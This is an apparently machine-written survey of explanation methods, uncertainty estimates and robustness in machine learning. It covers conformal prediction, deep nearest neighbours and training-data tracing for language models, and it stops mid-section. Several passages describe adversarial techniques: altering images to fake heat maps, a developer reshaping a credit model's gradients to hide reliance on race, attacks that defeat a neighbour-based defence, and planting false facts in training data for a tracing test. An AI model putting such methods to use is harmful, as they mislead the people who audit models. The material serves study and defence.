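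Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are consistent with this explanation. Moderate robust training reduced sensitivity off the surface and left sensitivity along it roughly constant. The gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images, which served as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. Stronger training reduced sensitivity along the surface as well, but accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less clear again. So even the claim that robustness makes explanations clearer holds only up to a point.

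The equivalence theorem works in both directions, but it does not establish that clear gradients make a model robust. It concerns shares of the model's sensitivity, not the total amount, so a model whose score is ten times as sensitive in every direction has the same 64%. The theorem also covers only vanishingly small random noise, which is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a better reason to doubt the reverse inference, that a model with clear explanations is robust. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, they prove that when a model's gradient changes slowly as the input changes, the gradient at an image is close to the direction that crosses the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was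 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for a robust one. They then used nearby boundaries to compute explanations for ordinary networks. The heat maps became sharper and more concentrated on the object, although the networks were no more robust than before.

Clarity and robustness therefore do not always occur together, and smoothness may well cause both. Roy Ganz and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model to have clearer gradients can make it more robust. Showing a radiologist a clearer picture would not have this effect, because it does not change the model.

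### Different explanations for the same prediction

A user who sees two almost identical images with the same output will probably expect the same explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how badly that expectation can fail. They took a photograph of a dog and the heat map of a photograph of a cat, and searched for a slightly altered dog photograph that minimised

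‖new heat map − cat's heat map‖² + γ‖new output − old output‖²

The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second, with weight γ, keeps the prediction close to the original. They ran the search on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. The heat maps were close to their targets, and the alterations to the photographs were barely visible. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. They also made one heat map spell out "this explanation was manipulated".

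This is possible because the prediction depends on the height of a function and the explanation on its slope. Someone who walks around a hill along a contour line stays at the same height while the uphill direction turns. On a broad hill it turns slowly, but on a small mound a few steps are enough. Consider the score

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂²) / 0.02

The inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart, and both have a score of 0.005. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, so the explanation attributes the score entirely to the first feature in one case and entirely to the second feature in the other.

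The 2019 theorem bounds how much the direction of the gradient can change between two inputs with the same output. The change is at most the largest curvature along a path that keeps the output constant, times the length of that path. In the example, the curvature is 100 and the path, a quarter of a circle, is 0.0157 long, so the bound is 1.57. The actual change is √2, or about 1.41. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, have kinks where the curvature is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the change there.

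Dombrowski and colleagues therefore recommend computing the heat map from a copy of the network with the kinks rounded off. In their tests, this recovered the original explanation from manipulated images, and even an attacker who knew about the rounding found the explanation much harder to manipulate. The unrounded network still makes the predictions, so the remedy protects people who read the explanation but has no effect on the model's errors. The heat map also now describes a slightly different function from the one making the predictions.

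Changing the network itself goes further. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a simpler bound that still holds if the output changes a little:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ H × L

Here L is the length of any path between the two inputs, and H is an upper limit on the size of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature in all directions together. They reduced H by penalising large weights, using smooth units instead of ReLU, and penalising curvature directly during training. The table shows the average correlation between the heat maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after they added random noise.

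| Explanation method | Original network | Network with low curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All five methods improved, with little loss of accuracy unless the penalties were strong. Random noise is an easier test than a deliberate search for a misleading heat map, though the bound applies to both.

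An input can lie close to the decision boundary even when the classifier has low curvature. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its gradient is the same at every input. If its weights are w = (3, 4), the input (0.02, 0.01) lies only 0.02 from the boundary, and a tiny change to the input can flip the prediction without changing the explanation.

Developers can also manipulate explanations by altering the model instead of the input. Suppose that every input in the training and test data has x₂ = 0. The models 3x₁ and 3x₁ + 1,000x₂ then return identical outputs on all the data, but the gradient of the second attributes nearly all of its output to x₂. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data lie on a surface, a developer can set the model's slopes perpendicular to that surface to any values without changing its outputs on the surface.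 A lender could use this to hide that a credit model relies on race. Validation on ordinary applicants would not reveal the manipulation, because the model's outputs for them would be unchanged.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation can be stable without being good. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish stability from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation captures how the model really reaches its output. A program that returned the same heat map for every scan would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that several explanation methods may agree and all be wrong, and that a single method's consistency is not enough for trust either.

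*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures the average change Δ in an explanation under small everyday variations, such as sensor noise or a retrained model, and defines a reliability index as 1/(1 + Δ). It found that popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, were often unstable even without an attacker. Mutual information between features and outputs was among the higher scorers, but it describes a whole dataset rather than explaining single predictions, so it has much less opportunity to vary.

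Some instability in explanations arises because the data allow several models, not because of the explanation method. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula, trained five kinds of model on them, and computed SHAP values for each. All five models had low error, but two reversed the order of the two least important factors, missed payments and credit utilisation. Each set of values may describe its own model fairly, but an explanation of one model is an unreliable guide to how credit scores work. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) gives a related warning that the choice of how to measure distance between data points can alter explanations even when performance is similar.

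Li also proves a theorem about explanations that simplify a model, such as a short list of rules that someone could use to make predictions. Suppose the rules predict nearly as well as the model on the original population, with average losses that differ by at most ε. Suppose also that there is some region A where the rules do worse than the model by at least δ on average. Now shift the population by drawing a fraction λ of cases from A and the rest as before. On the new population, the rules do worse than the model by at least

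λδ − ε

For example, suppose the rules match the model on adults but make 40 percentage points more errors on children, who are 2% of patients. The overall difference is 0.8 points, which a developer could easily overlook. If a hospital then gets 10% of its patients from a children's clinic and the rest from the original population, children make up 11.8% of the total and the difference rises to 4.7 points. With ε = 0.8 points, the theorem guarantees a difference of at least 3.2 points.

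The mathematics is sound, but Li goes too far in the plain-language summary by saying that the shift leaves the model unchanged. The theorem only limits the change in the model's average loss to λ times the largest possible loss. That limit is always at least as large as the gap the theorem guarantees, so the model could get worse too. The result also assumes that a bad region exists and that the shift goes towards it. A shift in another direction could make the rules look better. The theorem is best read as a reason to find out where a simplified explanation fails before relying on it for new patients. That requires measuring where the new patients fall, which is close to measuring data support.

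### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction starts from the opposite end. It accepts that a model's confidence may be unreliable and corrects for this with labelled cases that the model has not seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled cases from training, called the calibration data.
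2. Give each one a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Choose an error rate a, and find the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a) rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scans and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. The system then returns every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a new scan 55% for pneumonia, 35% for fluid and 10% for no finding, the prediction set is pneumonia and fluid. If it gives pneumonia 92%, the set contains only pneumonia.

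The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%. If the new scan and the 99 calibration scans come from the same population, the new scan's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90% (ties can only raise this probability). This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works, so the guarantee holds however poor the model is.

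A terrible model produces large prediction sets. If its scores were random numbers, each label would have about a 90% chance of inclusion, and a system with ten possible diagnoses would return about nine of them. A very small calibration set also leads to large prediction sets. With eight scans, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only safe choice is to return every label.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. With 99 scans in that set, the hospital's actual coverage (the share of future prediction sets that contain the true label) is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. More calibration data would narrow that range.

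### An average over patients

A larger limitation is that the guarantee averages over patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its sets could meet a 90% target by covering all of the familiar cases and none of the others. In a hospital whose patients are 90% adults, the sets could miss the correct answer for every child and still meet the target. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each possible input would solve the problem, but without strong assumptions this is generally impossible unless the sets become uselessly large.

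Because the guarantee is an average over all scans, the error rate in selective prediction can also be higher than the nominal rate. Suppose the hospital acts automatically when the set contains one diagnosis and refers the other cases to a radiologist. If half of all scans get a single diagnosis, all the misses could fall in that half. With a nominal error rate of 10%, up to 20% of the automatic decisions could then be wrong.

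Developers can calibrate separately for known groups, such as children and adults, and get the coverage guarantee for each. As Cresswell notes, this tends to produce larger prediction sets on average. It also leaves fewer calibration cases per group, so each group's actual coverage varies more. Groups that developers haven't defined get no separate guarantee.

### Coverage on a different population

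The ranking argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 scans is equally likely. This is true of scans drawn independently from one population. It is generally not true when the new scan comes from a new machine, and the guarantee then no longer holds, though the user gets no warning.

The larger the shift, the further coverage can fall. One measure of the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of at least 1 − a − ρ on coverage when this distance is at most ρ. If a hospital moves 5% of its patients to a new scanner, the distance is at most 0.05, so a 90% guarantee becomes 85%.

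The bound is usually uninformative when a model moves between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan's network could nearly always tell which collection an X-ray came from, so the distance between such collections must be close to 1, and the guaranteed coverage falls to zero. Actual coverage may be far better, because only changes that affect the scores matter. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction in training language models, calibrated a model on school mathematics problems and tested it on increasingly different material, up to very hard science questions. Coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum throughout. A hospital would need labelled cases of its own to know whether its coverage will hold up as well.

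Several extensions are meant to restore the guarantee, each under a different assumption. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration case by how many times as common such cases are in the new population as in the calibration data. If children are 2% of the calibration data and 20% of new patients, each child's score counts ten times and each adult's about 0.8 times. The method needs the correct ratio, which developers usually have to estimate. It also assumes that identical scans would have the same diagnosis probabilities at both hospitals, which fails if the hospitals label scans by different rules. Weighting also cannot correct for a group that is missing from the calibration data, such as children if none were included.

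Some hospitals have new scans but no labels for them. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on provisional labels produced by the classifier. Their lower limit on coverage depends on the classifier's original error and on how far the images of each class have shifted. In tests on three standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

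Zhou and colleagues assume less about the shift but need a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of it to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is right, and the rest to calibrate prediction sets based on the audit model's estimates. Average coverage then holds on the new population, however much it differs from the old training data, because the calibration cases come from that population. This guarantee lasts until the population shifts again, which may happen soon in fraud detection, their main example.

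A second version aims at cases where the old model is unreliable. Guaranteed coverage for any such group falls as the audit model makes more mistakes. If the audit model misclassifies 1% of all patients and the unreliable group is 20% of patients, guaranteed coverage in that group falls from 90% to 84.5%. The audit model can take distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement as inputs, so this is one way to turn data support into a formal guarantee. It returns a single number that mixes noisy data, the model's limitations and the shift, so widening the prediction sets where the old model is weak could make a system more reliable without explaining the uncertainty.

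### Coverage under attack

An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction collapses on CIFAR-10 as attacks get larger. The usual defence is to calculate a bound on how much an attack can change the scores, then raise the threshold by that amount, which enlarges the prediction sets. Suppose no attack of the permitted size can raise a score by more than 0.1. If the threshold on clean data is 0.7, the true label of a clean scan scores at most 0.7 in at least 90% of cases, and in those cases it scores at most 0.8 after an attack. Raising the threshold to 0.8 therefore keeps the 90% guarantee. The system then returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2, instead of 0.3, whether or not the scan was attacked.

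The methods establish that limit in different ways. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the approach to Asaf Gendler and colleagues, who in 2022 averaged the scores over many noisy copies of each input, because a small alteration can move such an average only so far. *One Sample is Enough* uses a single noisy copy, which saves most of the computation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. It also calculates, for all attack sizes at once, how far the coverage of ordinary, unwidened sets could fall, so a developer who wants small sets can find out how much coverage they risk losing.

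All these guarantees hold only for alterations within the chosen limit and distance measure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a mismatch between an altered input and clean calibration data, and the defences correct only that mismatch. Before any attack, the scans must still have come from the same population as the calibration data. A new scanner can change every pixel by more than the limit without any attack, and then no guarantee holds for either the original threshold or the wider one.

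## Experiments with predictions traced to training data

A coverage guarantee describes a whole population, so a radiologist cannot use it to check whether the training data contain anything like the scan on the screen. Deep k-nearest neighbours can help because it compares each prediction with similar training examples. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) use the agreement between those examples and the prediction to measure confidence, explain the prediction and defend against attack, so if explanation, uncertainty and robustness are connected, this method should show it.

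### How deep k-nearest neighbours works

A neural network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, later layers respond to larger shapes, and the last layer gives each class a score. The output of each layer is a list of numbers, so a computer can measure how close two images are at that layer.

The method leaves the trained network as it is. It replaces only the final step, called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The new procedure works as follows:

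1. Run every training image through the network and store each layer's output.
2. Run the new image through the network and find, at each layer, the k training images with the closest outputs. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity, and a high count means weak support.
4. As in conformal prediction, compute the same count for the true labels of several hundred calibration images.
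5. For each possible label of the new image, find the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high.
6. Predict the label with the largest share. That share is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers and 75 neighbours at each, a new image has 300 neighbours. Suppose the image is a handwritten 4, and 270 of its neighbours are 4s and 30 are 9s. The nonconformity of "4" is then 30. If 150 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 30 or more, the credibility is 150/750 = 0.2.

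Credibility is not the probability that the prediction is right. Papernot and McDaniel define a separate confidence score, which is 1 minus the share for the second-best label. In the example, the label "9" has a nonconformity of 270. If only 3 of the 750 calibration images have support that weak, confidence is 1 − 3/750 = 0.996. The image is almost certainly not a 9, but it has weaker support for the label "4" than most ordinary images have for their labels.

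The calibration step also limits how often the system abstains on ordinary images. Because the calibration images are themselves ordinary, at most about 20% of new ordinary images will have a credibility of 0.2 or less. A hospital that referred every scan with a credibility in that range would therefore refer up to about a fifth of its routine cases.

The score has a weakness as a measure of data support, because it counts labels and ignores distances. Every image has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, however remote they are, and if remote neighbours share a label, credibility is high. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the input can be either unfamiliar or ambiguous, which is the same objection Papernot and McDaniel raise to softmax probabilities. A user would have to look at the neighbours to guess the reason for a low score.

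### Unfamiliar images

Switching to neighbours hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers photographed from the street, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

Papernot and McDaniel then gave the two digit-recognition networks images unlike their training data. Some contained no digits, and others were digits rotated by 45 degrees, which networks classify badly unless they were trained on rotated images.

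| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Photographs of animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's opening pages put credibility below 10%, against 20–50% for softmax, but the figure for credibility holds only for the handwritten digits.

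The comparison also overstates the method's advantage, because the two scores use different scales. Softmax confidence was above 80% for most ordinary test images, while credibility was spread over a wider range, especially for house numbers. A low score on unfamiliar images is useful only if ordinary images score higher, and averages do not show how much the two groups overlap. Letters and animals are also easy to tell from digits, whereas a new X-ray machine would change the images much more subtly.

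Credibility was useful for finding wrong labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for predictions that had high credibility but contradicted the recorded label. They found a 4 labelled "9" and a 5 labelled "1", along with some images that were ambiguous even to people. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs. Correcting test labels gives a more accurate measure of the model's performance without improving the model, but developers could use a similar search on training labels.

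### Neighbours as explanations

Papernot and McDaniel tested neighbouring training images as explanations, using a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football that a widely used image network labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used this mistake to illustrate racial bias. The ten closest training images in the basketball class showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball had contributed to the mistake. When they cropped it out, the network labelled the photograph "racket", and the closest training images in that class showed white tennis players on grass.

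The cropping is better evidence of what caused the mistake than the neighbours are. Because the search covered only the predicted class, it would have returned basketball players whatever the cause. The neighbours did suggest which detail to remove, which is useful to a developer. But this is a single photograph, and Papernot and McDaniel say their result does not rule out racial bias. They propose removing ambiguous training images or adding new ones, but leave testing whether that would reduce such mistakes to future work.

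### Attacks and the reply

The method could serve as a defence because an adversarial example usually still resembles its true class in the early layers and resembles the wrong class only later, so disagreement among the neighbours should expose it. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with three standard attacks on ordinary networks. Using neighbours raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 0.7% to 94.4% against one attack, but only from 0.7% to 16.8% against another. Most predictions on attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5.

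Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack that, unlike those, was designed to fool the neighbour search. It succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers. They argue that these successes hardly count, because the altered images had become ambiguous to people or looked like the wrong digit.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, ran a harder test on handwritten digits, in which the attacker knew the network, its training data and its calibration set. The table compares their results with results from Papernot and McDaniel's own attack. Under the pixel limit, no pixel could change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the attacks, mean credibility is calculated only from the images that fooled the classifier.

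| Images | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's attack, pixel limit | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, pixel limit | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, limit on total change | 0.59% | 0.38 |

In May 2019, Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, replied that accuracy is the wrong measure because the defence is supposed to flag suspicious inputs. To defeat it, an attacker must obtain a wrong prediction with high credibility. They added that some of the altered digits were ambiguous, such as 3s with their loops closed to make 8s. They did not claim that the network is robust, and pointed out that the method leaves it unchanged.

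This is a fair answer to the 17.44% result, where mean credibility was only 0.10. Sitawarin and Wagner had considered rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1, but 28% of the attacked images would still pass. If the same share of the images that fooled the classifier passed, about 23 of every 100 attacked images would lead to an accepted error, compared with 83 without the rule. However, if rejected images count as errors, the rule lowers accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy task.

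The reply does not address the attack that reached a mean credibility of 0.38, and a later test makes that omission more serious. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to about 6%. When they used larger alterations, which were still smaller on average than Sitawarin and Wagner's, mean credibility reached 0.46. A credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of their attacked images but rejected 48% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, a hospital would refer nearly half of its unaltered scans and miss more than a quarter of the attacks.

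The defence is weak against an attacker who knows how it works, even by the standard Papernot and Frosst set. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning of attack than softmax confidence.

### Nearest neighbours in text, and weighted averages

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to six text classification tasks, again with almost no change in accuracy. They also scored each word's importance by removing it and measuring how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 when the same procedure used ordinary confidence.

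The attributions also exposed shortcuts in a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model must decide, for example, whether one sentence contradicts the other. The word "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction that contained it, which suggests that the model relied on the word instead of comparing the sentences. A developer could use this finding to repair the dataset, but Wallace and colleagues did not do that or test whether the classifiers were more robust.

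Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, trained networks to predict directly from training examples. Each example receives a weight w that shrinks with its distance d from the new input:

w = exp(−d²)

The probability of a class is its share of the total weight. The unscaled sum of that class's weights measures its support, and comparing this sum with the sums for calibration cases gives a credibility score.

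If the examples labelled "pneumonia" have a combined weight of 1.8 and all others 0.2, the probability of pneumonia is 1.8/2 = 90%. For a much less familiar scan, the weights might be 0.0018 and 0.0002. The probability is still 90%, but the total weight, or support, is a thousand times smaller. Because the weights depend on distance, this approach can distinguish an unfamiliar scan from an ambiguous one, where both classes would have large weights.

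Accuracy was about the same as with softmax on eight of nine datasets and 1.4 percentage points lower on the ninth, which covers forest types. Card and colleagues then left one forest type out of training and tested the network on it. Mean credibility was 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a softmax network whose probabilities they had calibrated in the same way. The prediction is based on the weighted sum, so the sum is a faithful explanation if the user sees all of it. A short list of examples can mislead, since the five nearest alone gave the same answer as the full sum for 98% of small photographs but only 77% of forest cases. Card and colleagues left testing whether such explanations help people to later work.

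### Matching the words of language models

Tracing is harder for language models, which learn from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Most developers keep their training text private, so much of this research uses models with public training data, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for word-for-word matches with the model's response. It keeps the longest and most unusual matching passages and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length. If the model writes that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document with the same words and check its source.

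Liu and colleagues measured whether the documents OLMoTrace found were relevant. For an early version, an expert's relevance ratings over 98 conversations averaged 1.90 out of 3 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. They did not measure whether users noticed more errors. They state that the tool is not meant to improve the model's output, and that a match does not show what caused the output or prove that the output is true. A popular falsehood could match thousands of web pages. OLMoTrace is therefore one of the explanations that only inform people, unless a user acts on what it finds.

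Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, so OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks.

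### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions aim at causes instead of matching words. They estimate how much worse the model would do on a given output if developers removed one training example and retrained. Retraining once for every example would be far too expensive, so the method uses gradients of the model's error, taken over its parameters instead of the input features. In simplified form,

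influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ g(example)

where g is the gradient and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training error. If H has no effect, the influence is just the sum of the products of matching entries. For a model with two parameters and an output with gradient (1, 2), a training example with gradient (2, 1) has influence 2 + 2 = 4. An example with gradient (2, −1) has influence 2 − 2 = 0, so removing it should make no difference.

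The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. For large models, H is also too big to compute exactly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three approximations still find the right examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained further copies without the sentences that contained a particular fact or type of grammar. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, so that the removed sentences were known to matter. A good method should rank those sentences near the top of the training examples.

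The methods worked better for phrases like "there are few cars" than for facts. For such phrases, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction. For facts, the best result was 35% on a general collection of public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. In a typical failure, a question about the capital of France led to sentences that mentioned Paris but not France. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by one of the methods contained only one of the fact's two names. Sindlinger and colleagues consider many of these sentences indirectly relevant, but they would give little help to a user who wanted to check the fact.

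A model's ability to recall some facts may not depend on any small set of training sentences. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had at least ten training sentences naming both parts of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that named both parts, along with many that named only one, and retrained the model. It still answered correctly on about 400 of those 660. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the test was multiple choice, so the model could sometimes choose the right answer from general patterns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related problem it calls dilution. Tracing got worse when more documents repeated a fact, or when the data contained misleading sentences with similar wording. A well-supported fact can therefore be harder to trace than a rare one, because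 removing any single source makes little difference.

Tracing has reduced errors in at least one controlled setting. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered names in training examples, such as by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". The model learned that an Italian cheese came from Canada, and it could then give "Canada" as the place where an Italian businessman died. For each altered name, the researchers removed the ten examples that tracing ranked as most influential and retrained the model. It then gave fewer false answers than when simpler methods chose the ten examples, so the improvement came from better selection.

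This is good evidence that tracing can help developers repair a model, but the case was favourable because the researchers knew which answers were wrong and had planted the cause themselves. An ordinary mistake may come from thousands of documents, or from a lack of relevant ones.

### Using the training text to catch errors

A developer can also count how often something appears in the training text and treat a low count as a warning. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. Using models trained on 1.3 trillion public tokens, they tested whether the training-text counts of short word sequences from questions and answers predicted wrong answers.

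For open-ended questions, the counts alone predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words predicted errors better. Adding the counts to those probabilities helped a little on two of the three sets of questions. On TriviaQA, for example, a simple classifier's accuracy at spotting wrong answers rose from 77.3% to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a single cut-off on the model's probabilities reached 64.2%, and results varied widely between runs. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was repeating stock phrases.

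Those counts mostly measure whether a topic or an answer is common, and not whether the training text connects the two. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, check the connection and act on the result automatically. Their system makes two checks:

- Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it looks up the question in Wikipedia and gives the model what it finds.
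- After each sentence, it extracts the claims and checks whether the two names in each claim ever occur within the same 1,000 tokens. If they never do, it searches for that claim and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In one case, a model named the wrong director for a film with little sign of doubt, but the training text never mentioned that director and the film together. Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions that require facts from several articles. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

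| When the system searches Wikipedia | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.1 | 28.5 | 33.3 |
| Once, before answering | 23.7 | 28.9 | 37.4 |
| After every sentence | 21.1 | 28.8 | 34.6 |
| When the model's own uncertainty is high (best of four methods) | 25.3 | 29.7 | 36.0 |
| When training counts are low | 32.7 | 41.7 | 46.8 |

The gains are large, but better search terms may explain part of them, because the methods differ in what they search for as well as when. A comparison within the 7-billion-parameter model keeps the search terms the same. With only the check before answering, the system searched 0.76 times per question on average and got 27.6% right, compared with 23.7% when it searched once for every question. Using counts to decide when to search therefore seems to direct searches to questions where they help and avoid some that would do harm.

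Removing the check on each sentence lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing the check before answering lowered it by 2.5 points. The sentence check is the part that most resembles an explanation, because it identifies the unsupported claim and the system uses that claim to choose its search. Min and colleagues' results do not show how much of the benefit comes from identifying the claim and how much from searching again. Running the same number of searches for randomly chosen claims would separate the two effects.

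The checks may pass a false claim because two names can occur together in a passage that is about something different. They may also fail a true claim because the training text has "New York City" where the model wrote "NYC", though this only causes an unnecessary search. Events that happened after the training data were collected have no counts.

Counts from OLMo's training text also helped models whose own training data are secret. On the same questions, GPT-5-chat got 59.7% right with the system, compared with 51.0% with the best alternative. Min and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the web pages that different developers use. Because of this overlap, the counts may partly measure how widely people have written about a fact, as well as what a particular model had the chance to learn. This hardly matters for catching errors, but it matters when a user takes a low count as the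 reason the model was wrong.

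## Tests of uncertainty estimates under changed inputs and attack

A system can abstain, look something up or call a doctor when an uncertainty score is high, even if nobody knows why it is high. To make the system more reliable, an explanation has to improve on what the score achieves by itself.

Suppose a hospital's model makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans. The hospital defers the 200 most uncertain scans to a radiologist, and these contain 60 of the errors. The other 800 scans contain 40, so the error rate on the scans the model handles alone falls from 10% to 5%.

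As in the earlier referral example, the model is no more robust. The hospital's gain depends on what happens to the deferred scans, on which the model errs 30% of the time. If the radiologist errs on 5% of them, that adds 10 errors, for a total of 50. If the scans are so poor that the radiologist also errs on 30%, the total returns to 100 and the hospital has paid for 200 readings for no benefit. If no radiologist is free, 200 patients wait for a diagnosis.

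The risk-coverage curve plots the trade-off at every threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and risk is the error rate on those cases. The table extends the example with invented figures for other thresholds.

| Scans deferred | Coverage | Risk if deferred at random | Risk with the uncertainty score | Risk with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
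| 100 | 90% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| 200 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 400 | 60% | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend comparing methods by their average risk over all thresholds, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Many earlier studies used AUROC to measure how well a score separates a model's errors from its correct predictions. AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so a training method could improve it by making the model less accurate, if the extra errors were easy to spot.

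ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it separated errors from correct predictions better than dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had a lower average risk, 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

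### A baseline that is hard to beat

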